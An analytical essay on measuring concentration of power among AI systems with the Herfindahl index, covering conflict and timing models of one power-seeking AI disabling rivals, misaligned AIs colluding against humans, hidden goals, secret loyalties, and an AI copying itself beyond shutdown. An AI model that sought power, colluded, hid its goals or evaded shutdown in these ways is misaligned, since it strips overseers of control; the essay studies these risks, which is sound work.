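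A simple calculation shows why the threshold is at k = 1. Suppose two agents commit the same fraction of their holdings to fighting each round, and the contest then redivides all the resources. If one agent is R times as large as the other, it commits R times as much to fighting and ends the round Rᵏ times as large. The ratio therefore moves toward one when k is below 1 and away from one when k is above 1. With k = 2 and an initial split of 55 to 45, the leader's share rises to 60, 69, 83 and 96 percent, and H passes 0.9 in the fourth round. With k = 1.1, the same process takes 28 rounds.

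H can also come close to one when k is slightly below 1, if one agent is more aggressive. Suppose the agents start with equal holdings and one always devotes a 20 percent larger fraction of its holdings to fighting. The ratio of its holdings to another agent's then settles at 1.2^(k/(1 − k)).

| Decisiveness k | Aggressive agent's share | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 0.56 |
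| 0.9 | 84% | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 97% | 0.94 |
| 1 or more | Approaches 100% | Approaches 1 |

A weaker agent could respond by fighting harder. With k = 2 and a split of 80 to 20, it can hold its position by devoting twice the leader's fraction of resources to fighting. At 95 to 5 it would need more than four times the leader's fraction, which is impossible if the leader already uses a quarter of its resources. Any small loss also makes its position harder to hold in the next round.

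Hirshleifer finds that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness (k) is low enough and each contestant's income is above the minimum it needs to survive. The minimum income can limit the number of contestants even when k is low. If total resources are 100, everyone spends 40 percent on fighting and each contestant needs 8 to survive, the remaining 60 can support at most seven equal contestants, so H is at least 0.14.

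Anarchy can break down without one agent winning. It can give way to a hierarchy, but also to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds territory or stocks long enough to defend them. *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer 2009, a book-chapter version of the article) gives the example of fish in the open sea, which eat what they find and move on. H, measured over food eaten, could be very low there.

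Anarchy may remain stable even when decisiveness is high if the contestants are groups. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, adds a collective action problem to Hirshleifer's model and finds that fighting and production can remain stable with k above 1, although high decisiveness still makes the balance easier to upset. Stability is possible probably because members of a group share what it wins, so each has an incentive to let the others fight. In a group of ten that splits its winnings equally, a member who puts in an extra unit of effort gets only a tenth of the gain.

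Which of the two results applies to AI depends on what acts as one agent. Copies of a model that all pursue one goal would resemble Hirshleifer's single-minded contestants. Members of a coalition of companies or states would each prefer that someone else contribute. This could make a unified AI more dangerous than a human alliance with equal resources.

### Winners that never meet

Several winners can also survive if they do not compete directly. In Chen (2024), in *Winners Take All*, agents form a network and each takes resources from weaker agents it is connected to. If agent i holds xᵢ and the connection between i and j has strength aᵢⱼ, i gains from j at the rate

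aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)xᵢxⱼ,

and j loses the same amount. The total never changes. Chen proves that the holdings always settle down, with some agents left with nothing. Any two surviving agents either have no direct connection or hold equal amounts, and the equal case is unstable because a small difference would grow.

In one example, three agents are arranged in a row and each competes only with its neighbors. If they hold 40, 20 and 40 percent of the resources, the outer agents absorb the middle one and H settles at 0.5. If they hold 30, 40 and 30 percent, the middle agent takes everything and H goes to 1. H starts at 0.36 in the first case and 0.34 in the second, so the group that starts less concentrated ends in a monopoly.

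With the total set to 1, each connected pair adds 2aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²xᵢxⱼ to the rate of change of H. This term is never negative, so H never falls in this model. In a growth race H can fall while a small agent is overtaking a large one, but here a smaller agent never gains from a larger one.

Two AI developers that serve different industries, or two states that cannot reach each other, might coexist in this way. Their separation would offer little protection if a general-purpose AI could compete everywhere, because new connections would then form between the surviving agents.

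### More contestants can mean fewer winners

*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) studies a contest that repeats over generations. Each agent inherits power, loses some of it to depreciation, and invests in building more. One agent then wins all of that period's resources, with a probability that depends on the differences between the agents' levels of power. The model predicts three kinds of stable outcome: everyone has equal power, a few agents have equal power and the rest have none, or one agent has all of it. In each case, H over power is 1/n, where n is the number of agents with any power, so it reaches 1 only when one agent has all of it.

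Papazyan finds that in large enough societies, unchecked competition always concentrates power among a few agents. In the standard version of this contest, when an agent with probability p of winning adds power, that probability rises at the rate p(1 − p). The rate is 0.25 for each of two equal rivals but about 0.01 for each of a hundred, which may be too little to justify replacing power lost to depreciation. If two agents are well ahead of the other 98, they still have nearly as much incentive to keep up with each other as two rivals alone would, while those behind become discouraged and stop investing.

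This is a reason not to assume that many AI agents would keep each other in check. But H can stay well below one when a few agents rule. With three equal rulers, it is 0.33. Papazyan's agents also care only about their own generation, and the results change if they are very patient.

In this model, an agent with all the power still loses some contests. In the standard version, each agent's chance of winning is proportional to e raised to its power. An agent with a power of 3 wins about 69 percent of contests against nine rivals with zero power. H is then 1 when calculated from power but only 0.49 when calculated from long-run winnings. For H calculated from winnings to reach 0.9, the agent would need a power of about 5.1.

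### Attack, defence and the time between rivals

The models above compare how strong agents are. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper written for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, argue that timing may matter more for advanced AI. They consider two AIs that seek power and improve themselves, one of which starts developing earlier. The leader wants to disable its rival before the rival can defend itself. Their model has four quantities:

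- Takeoff time is how long an AI needs to become able to plan an attack or a defence and to act freely.
- Lag time is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to prepare a defence.

Counting from the start of its own takeoff, the leader can attack after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower has a defence ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so the outcome is unipolar exactly when

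attack time < lag time + defence time.

The formula favours the leader, because the follower survives only if attack takes longer than defence by more than the whole lag. The leader therefore wins whenever defence takes longer than attack, or whenever the lag is longer than the attack time. If the lag were 4.4 months, Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, a defence that took three months less to prepare than an attack would still come too late.

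Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as random and normally distributed. The table gives their two examples, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Nearly 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

In the second example, lag plus defence time is 12 less than attack time on average. If the three times are independent, the standard deviation of this difference is √(9 + 9 + 1), or 4.4, so a unipolar outcome would require a result 2.75 standard deviations from the average. The near-certainty that this won't happen depends on very precise estimates. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time were 10 instead of 3, the probability of a unipolar outcome would be about 20 percent.

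The paper also shows how to get a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome from rough beliefs about which time is longest. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might be 92 percent confident that the lag or the defence time exceeds the attack time. The probability of a unipolar outcome is then at least 92 percent. In the remaining 8 percent of cases, attack takes longest, but the leader might win some of those too.

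They lean towards thinking that attack will be faster than defence, based on cybersecurity research. But that research also finds that defenders may gain the advantage when both sides invest heavily. *Deception and Detection* (*International Security*, 2026) goes further and argues that AI automation helps cyber defence more than offence, because offence requires creative deception. If this is right, it weakens the case for a unipolar outcome, but under the formula the follower still has to make up its lag.

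### What the timing model assumes

The basic model makes eight assumptions. Relaxing them mostly makes a unipolar outcome less likely.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Each AI acts as soon as it can | The leader attacks only if the expected gain justifies the risk |
| The leader only attacks and the follower only defends | Little, because these are usually still their best choices |
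| Each AI knows whether it leads | Doubt makes both more inclined to defend |
| There are only two AIs | The leader must beat every rival in time |
| An attack works unless the defence is ready | Relative strength matters, and so does the pace of takeoff |
| There is only one round | A leader that fails might try again |
| Neither AI knows what the other has chosen | A follower that sees an attack coming will defend |
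| The AIs cannot bargain | Both may survive if they gain enough from trade |

Whether the leader attacks depends on how bad failure would be. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It attacks if its chance of success is above (60 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 20 percent. If failure is worth 0, perhaps because other AIs would retaliate, the threshold rises to 60 percent. If a failed attack is no worse than peace, any chance of success is enough.

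Doubt about who is ahead has a similar effect. Suppose the follower's takeoff ends six months after the leader's, an attack takes four months and a defence takes two. An AI that knows it leads is sure to succeed, because its attack comes four months after its takeoff ends and the follower can't have a defence ready until month eight. If it is the follower, its attack comes in month ten, and the leader can have a defence ready by month two. An AI that thinks it has an even chance of leading therefore has at most a 50 percent chance of success against a rival that defends itself.

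The leader needs a separate success against each rival, so more rivals mean more successes. If it has a 90 percent chance of beating each of five rivals and the chances are independent, it has a 59 percent chance of beating all five. But the chances may well be correlated, since a method that defeats one AI could defeat others built the same way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect more AIs to make a unipolar outcome less likely. Papazyan's model implies the opposite, because its weaker agents fall behind through discouragement and nobody has to defeat them all at once.

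Takeoff time cancels out only because both AIs in the model have the same takeoff and success is all-or-nothing. Bostrom argued that the pace of takeoff matters. In his example, a project needs nine months to go from human-level AI to the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead becomes superintelligent three months before its follower reaches the nine-month point. If relative strength affects the chance of a successful attack, such a leader would have a large advantage that the basic model omits.

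The assumption that the AIs cannot bargain needs explaining, because both sides could usually avoid the losses of a fight by agreeing on its likely result. Following the political scientist James Fearon, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons why they might fight anyway. Each has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it, and neither can trust the other to keep its promises. Any resources the follower handed over would also strengthen the leader and make a later attack more attractive. AIs that could make binding promises might avoid fighting, and a binding agreement among all of them could amount to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if H over their resources stayed low.

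The assumption that there is only one round may favour a multipolar outcome more than any other assumption. If defences became outdated and the leader had a 10 percent chance each year of finding its rival unprepared, the chance of a unipolar outcome would reach 88 percent after 20 years.

### H can jump without warning

The timing model does not include shares of resources. With two AIs of equal computing power, H could go from 0.5 the day before an attack to 1 the day after. With ten, it could go from 0.1 to 1. A low or even falling H is therefore no evidence that an attack is unlikely.

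This differs from the contest with k = 2, where H went from 0.505 to 0.52, 0.57, 0.72 and 0.93, and from increasing returns, where it rose late but continuously. An observer who measured often enough would see the rise begin in both of those cases, but in the timing model even frequent measurement of the shares would show no early sign of a rise.

Averages can also hide the jump. If H is 0.25 and there is a 30 percent chance that a successful attack will raise it to 1 within a year, its expected value at the end of the year is 0.475. Yet the actual value will almost certainly be close to either 0.25 or 1.

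An index of who could disable whom would give some warning. If the unit of time is days, the leader in the first numerical example can attack 6 days after its takeoff ends, and the follower has no defence until day 63. For those 57 days the leader could overrule the follower whenever it chose, so H over the ability to overrule would already be 1. This ability would be much harder to measure than computing power, because an AI or its developer has good reason to hide how close it is to being able to attack, and nobody may know whether a defence works until someone tests it.

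### Coalitions and deterrence

The jungle economy model assumes that agents cannot form coalitions, and its result changes if weak agents can combine. Suppose three agents have 40, 35 and 25 percent of resources, and strength is proportional to resources. The two weaker agents can defeat the leader together. If they divided its holdings in proportion to their own, they would have 58 and 42 percent of resources, and H would rise from 0.35 to 0.51. The larger survivor could then take everything from the smaller one.

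The smallest agent can foresee this, so it should refuse to help eliminate the leader. By the same reasoning, if any two agents removed the third, one of the two would be left exposed. If all three look ahead, none of them disappears and H stays near 0.35. This protection ends when one agent has more than half of the strength, since no coalition can then stop it. If its rivals are many and tiny, H over resources is only about 0.25 at that point.

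Coalitions can also deter an AI that has to buy its strength. In the earlier example with equal holdings and a = 0.5, the AI takes everything. Suppose the strongest 40 percent of people form an alliance. Going from strength 0.6 to 1 gains the AI 0.4 in resources and costs 0.16, so the alliance deters it if joint defence adds more than 0.24 to the cost. If deterred, the AI keeps 56 percent of what remains, and H is 0.31 if each person counts as one agent.

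Alliances in contests are most useful when fighting is decisive. Suppose a leader puts 40 units of effort into a contest and two rivals put in 30 each.

| Decisiveness k | Rivals' combined winnings if they fight separately | If they pool their effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 53% | 69% |

The rivals gain from pooling only when k is above 1, which is also when there is a risk of monopoly. They therefore have an incentive to balance against the leader when it is needed, although each would still prefer the other to do most of the fighting.

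An agreement not to attack each other is much weaker than pooling resources. In Chen's model, if two agents with 30 percent each stop competing but face a leader with 40 percent separately, the leader still takes everything. If they act as one agent with 60 percent, they take everything from the leader. H is then 1 if the alliance counts as one agent and 0.5 if it counts as two. The two members may also have to decide again whether to trust each other.

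In the timing model, a coalition has to be ready before the leader attacks. Followers could share a defence as soon as one of them had it, so the shortest lag in the group would apply to all of them. They could also threaten to retaliate, but a disabled AI cannot retaliate, so deterrence works best if some members would survive a first attack. Deterrence could fail if the leader expected to disable them all at once. A leader that saw a coalition forming might also attack before the coalition was ready.

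## What the index says about catastrophic risk

Fights and alliances among AIs affect how many of them survive, but they don't determine whether people would be safer with one survivor or several. When H is near one, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether a single agent's goals are good. A low H avoids that dependence but brings other dangers, and people can lose all their power while H stays low.

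### The case for several powerful AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who built the timing model of attack and defence, think a multipolar outcome would be safer. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it is aligned. If many survive, about 10 percent of them will be aligned, so humanity will almost certainly have some powerful advocates.

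People might also keep some influence when most AIs are not aligned, as small states do by joining coalitions. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), adds that an AI might stop a rival from exterminating humans if human extinction would help the rival more than it would help the first AI. Neither AI has to care about people for this to work, but the protection lasts only while human survival is useful to one of them.

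The prospect of total control may also make AIs more dangerous. Different goals call for control over different parts of the world, so there is often no general answer to which option gives an agent more power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the usual argument that AIs will seek power may therefore predict little about many of their choices. The argument predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because such power would serve almost any goal. If so, AIs with very different goals have more reason to seek control in a world where H could approach one.

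### How much of the gamble spreading removes

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give no formula for their 10 percent example, but one follows from the definition of H. Suppose each agent is aligned with probability p, independently of the others, and let A be the combined share of resources that aligned agents hold. On average A equals p, however the agents divide the resources. Spreading power therefore does not raise the expected aligned share at all. It changes the variance. Agent i contributes p(1 − p)sᵢ², and adding this up over all agents gives

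variance of A = p(1 − p)H.

With p = 0.1, the standard deviation of A is 0.30 when H is 1 and 0.095 when H is 0.1.

Similar AIs may well succeed or fail together. If r is the correlation between any two agents' alignment, each pair of different agents adds r × p(1 − p) times the product of their shares, counted once in each order. Those products sum to 1 − H, so

variance of A = p(1 − p)(r + (1 − r)H).

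The expression r + (1 − r)H has the same form as the earlier sum for agents that partly act as one, but here r measures how similar the agents' goals are instead of how much they coordinate. The table gives the standard deviation of A for p = 0.1.

| H | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

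Replacing one AI with ten equal ones cuts the standard deviation by two thirds if they are independent, but by less than a tenth if their correlation r is 0.8. At that correlation, adding more AIs makes almost no difference. Spreading resources among similarly trained systems therefore does little to reduce the risk.

A smaller gamble also isn't always better. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity may survive if "a critical mass" of AIs is aligned, and their argument depends heavily on how large that mass must be. The next table gives the chance of reaching a critical mass of different sizes, again with p = 0.1.

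| Aligned share that humanity needs | One AI | Ten equal AIs, r = 0 | Ten equal AIs, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 21% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 13% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% | 8% |

(The last column assumes that, with probability 0.8, one draw settles the alignment of all ten AIs, and that otherwise each has its own draw. Other patterns with the same r would give somewhat different figures.)

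Ten independent AIs are much safer than one if a single aligned AI among the ten is enough to protect people. If the aligned AIs need half of all power, ten independent AIs will almost never include enough aligned ones, and a single AI is the better gamble. The decisiveness of conflict, k, is a rough guide to which case applies. Aligned agents that put in 10 percent of the fighting effort against a united 90 percent would keep 25 percent of the resources if k is 0.5, but only about 1 percent if k is 2.

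### How alike AI systems are

AIs can have a high r without resembling each other, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) mentions this uncertainty as one source of correlation between the safety of different developers' systems. Suppose there is a one-in-eight chance that alignment is easy. If it is, each AI has an independent 80 percent chance of being aligned. Otherwise, none is aligned. Any single AI then has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, but r is 0.78. With ten AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 12.5 percent, only slightly higher than with one.

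When r is 1, H drops out of the formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this case, citing work by Kleinberg and Raghavan. When many institutions use the same model, their errors are perfectly correlated, and they lose the benefit of having diverse decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained on the same data have a similar problem. It also cites research showing that equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions about the same person, so similar performance does not guarantee a high r.

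The largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

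Some of this agreement would probably arise between unrelated minds, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the similarity had practical effects in a hiring simulation where each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 75 percent if every firm had used the same model and 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent.

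*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of classroom transcripts, where models agreed with each other more than with human experts. It suggests that this happens because the models share large amounts of internet training text and the same basic training objective.

There is also evidence that developers can make models behave differently. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with nearly identical reasoning scores could react in opposite ways when a user started from a false premise. It concludes that this behaviour reflects each developer's priorities.

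None of these studies measures whether models would have the same goals if they had real power. Developers can observe and adjust how a model treats a mistaken user, so differences in manner seem a weak reason to expect a low r. If common training methods tend to produce a hidden goal, it could appear in every developer's models, even those that differ in manner.

### Wars, races and bargains

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that several AIs might fight a long war that none can win, in which humanity would be like a "civilian casualty". They concede that if persistent conflict were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer. The likelihood required depends on r. If humanity needs one ally among ten independent AIs, a single AI is the better choice only if war would ruin that outcome more than 85 percent of the time. With r = 0.8, the threshold drops to 52 percent.

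Competition could also make each AI less safe. Carlsmith argues that a developer who would be cautious with a secure lead may take more risks when rivals are close, which pushes the rivals to take more risks too. Having more developers raises the chance that at least one is reckless or overconfident. He doesn't treat a race to the bottom as inevitable, because drug companies compete hard, but regulation and liability seem to keep their safety standards up.

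The number of developers matters most if one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose alignment usually works, with p = 0.9. A single AI is then aligned 90 percent of the time, but ten independent AIs are all aligned only 35 percent of the time. If the AIs are similar, with r = 0.8, the chance that all ten are aligned rises to 79 percent. The case for many AIs is therefore strongest when alignment usually fails and an aligned AI can protect people from the others, and weakest when alignment usually works and a single failure causes a catastrophe.

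An attempt to end the AI race by winning it, and so bring H close to one, could cause a catastrophe before it succeeded. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

Finally, the AIs might cooperate with each other and leave people out. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes a disagreement about this risk. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, presents the hope that a variety of AIs would check each other as the branches of American government do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that AIs with different goals could cooperate well enough to act as one towards humans. People would then in effect face a single agent, even if H among the AIs was low.

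*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that people shouldn't rely on playing AIs off against each other, even if the AIs' goals conflict with each other as well as with humanity's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how an alliance between such AIs could hold. They might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or build a third AI together while watching each other's work. They could then respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's. European states similarly negotiated rules for claiming African territory in the 1880s without including any Africans.

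Whether people can play AIs off against each other may also depend on how well AIs can verify each other. An AI that could hide its goals from people might hide them from other AIs too.

### What rival AIs would take from people

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares rival AIs with a monopolist in a formal model. An AI that cares nothing for people wants the zinc they produce and is too strong for them to punish. If it takes everything, it gains S now but only s in each later period, because people move some of their production to a rival's territory. If it takes a moderate amount, it gains T every period and people stay. It takes the moderate amount if

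δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present. With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, any δ of at least 0.5 is enough.

People cannot flee from a monopolist, but they have little reason to keep producing if it takes everything. The monopolist therefore faces the same inequality, and it also restrains itself if it is patient. In the model, therefore, rivals make restraint more likely only if they change the payoffs. Rivals help people when the AI is impatient, because people can escape after the first theft instead of losing everything in every period. Thompson also expects rivals to compete by taking less, although T is a fixed number in his equations.

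Two AIs are enough to give people an alternative, so much of the benefit is available at an H of 0.5. The benefit disappears if the two collude, and Thompson then treats them as a monopolist.

Thompson's bleakest case can arise when many AIs each have only a weak claim to what people produce. Each may get just one chance to take it and has no stake in future output. People could respond by producing only what they need to live, so an AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance. Thompson considers people worse off here than under a patient monopolist, though in his equations a patient enough AI does pay the full price. In his ranking, a few rivals are better than one AI but many insecure ones may be worse, so danger does not fall steadily as H falls.

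All of this assumes that human work is worth something to the AIs. Thompson argues that it would be, because even an AI that was better than people at everything would gain by leaving some tasks to them. This ensures that people have something to sell, but their earnings might not pay for the land and energy they need, and an AI might gain more by using them itself.

### A low index with no human share

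Carlsmith's main concern is that people could permanently lose power to AIs, and he argues that it matters less whether they lose it to one AI or to many. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans even though no single human or institution rules the world.

If ten AIs hold all the power in equal shares, people have none, yet H is only 0.1. An H of 0.1 is below 0.18, the antitrust threshold for high concentration. The table shows H for ten equal AIs as the human share falls, with the holders counted in three ways.

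| Human share | H over the AIs alone | H with each person as a holder | H with humanity as one holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

H over the AIs alone stays at 0.10 as humans lose power. Suppose humans hold a total share h, spread over billions of people whose individual shares are too small to affect the index. H over everyone is then (1 − h)² times the index for the AIs, which rises only to 0.10 as h falls to zero. Counting humanity as one holder adds h², and the index then falls from 0.81 to about 0.09 before rising slightly at the end. An analyst who relied on this last version would mistake humanity's loss of power for a healthy spread of power.

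*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists a gradual, irreversible loss of human control as one possible form of catastrophe, but stresses that anyone who predicts it must show why safeguards and recovery would fail. Carlsmith would consider the human position tenuous once nearly all the most capable AIs sought power against human wishes and such AIs drove most scientific and economic growth. Neither condition specifies how AIs divide power among themselves.

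If humans kept some share of power, it might be enough for them to live on. Carlsmith notes that people who could not take power back from AIs, or were unwilling to make the sacrifices required, might compromise by sharing it with them. The value of that compromise would depend on whether the AIs had reason to keep to it.

### Power that people hold through AI

People can also hold concentrated power through AIs that obey them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as separate risks. Better alignment reduces the first risk but may increase the second if "aligned" only means obedient to the owner. In the variance formula, p should therefore be the chance that an agent serves humanity, which depends on its controller as well as its training.

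Hadshar explains in *Extreme power concentration* that large projects have always needed many people, who could refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A small group with enough AI workers would not need to persuade anyone. Governments would also have less reason to look after citizens if most tax revenue came from AI companies instead of workers.

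She describes several ways an automated military could make a coup possible. Its designers might train the systems to obey a particular official instead of the law. A developer might give them secret loyalties, so that they behaved normally until the coup began. Someone with much better hacking tools could seize or disable many systems at once. A coup could be a large step towards control of the world, but it would not be enough by itself, since no single government makes all the important decisions.

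Secret loyalties would make H especially misleading. If the military AIs of many states all secretly answered to one person, H calculated from actual control would be 1, but the published figures would not show it.

Hadshar's fictional scenario shows how this could happen without a coup. A company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI. If the other six members are independent, H over seats is 0.19. A proposed merger would give Apex and a rival 60 percent of the computing power used for American AI systems, so H over computing power would be between 0.36 and 0.52. Neither figure is close to one, but the council's AI advisers all run on Apex's technology and subtly favour its interests, so by 2035 the two companies' executives could take control whenever they liked.

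Power is far less concentrated than that today. Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. She also lists factors that could keep power dispersed, such as more frontier developers or an intelligence explosion that stalled and let others catch up.

An unaligned AI and a dictator with obedient AIs could produce the same H, but they call for different precautions. The human share is zero in the first case and 100 percent in the second, though a few people hold nearly all of it. The second case can also lead to the first, because a dictator who relied on AIs for everything might eventually lose control of them.

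### What to report beside H

An analyst using H as a warning sign would also need to report the human share, measured by control rather than legal ownership, because people might own every company in the world while AIs made all the decisions in them. A better measure would be the fraction of important decisions that people could still reverse, weighted by the resources involved.

The report should also name who can redirect or shut down each agent, and recalculate H with those controllers as the holders. Ownership records would identify some of these controllers but would miss secret loyalties. Finding those would require auditing the systems. Hadshar considers such audits, along with better security inside AI companies, among the more practical precautions.

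If r measures how similar the agents' goals are, the useful figure is r + (1 − r)H. Testers could estimate r by putting every major model in the same tempting situations and recording whether they misbehaved in the same ones. The estimate would be rough, and it would be unreliable if some AIs recognised the test. With H at 0.1, the figure is 0.28 if r is 0.2 and 0.82 if r is 0.8, so uncertainty about r could matter far more than any error in measuring the shares.

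The remaining item is whether anyone can remove the leader, and how much time and what resources that would take. Voters can dismiss a government, and customers can leave a supplier if another has room for them. An AI that runs on 95 percent of the world's computing power, which puts H at 0.90 or higher, may be fairly safe if its operators can reliably switch it off within an hour. An AI with 30 percent, where H could be as low as 0.09, could be much more dangerous if it had copied itself onto computers that nobody could find. The answer needs regular checking, because Hadshar expects people who gain such power to use AI to secure it, which could make them harder to remove without changing anyone's share.
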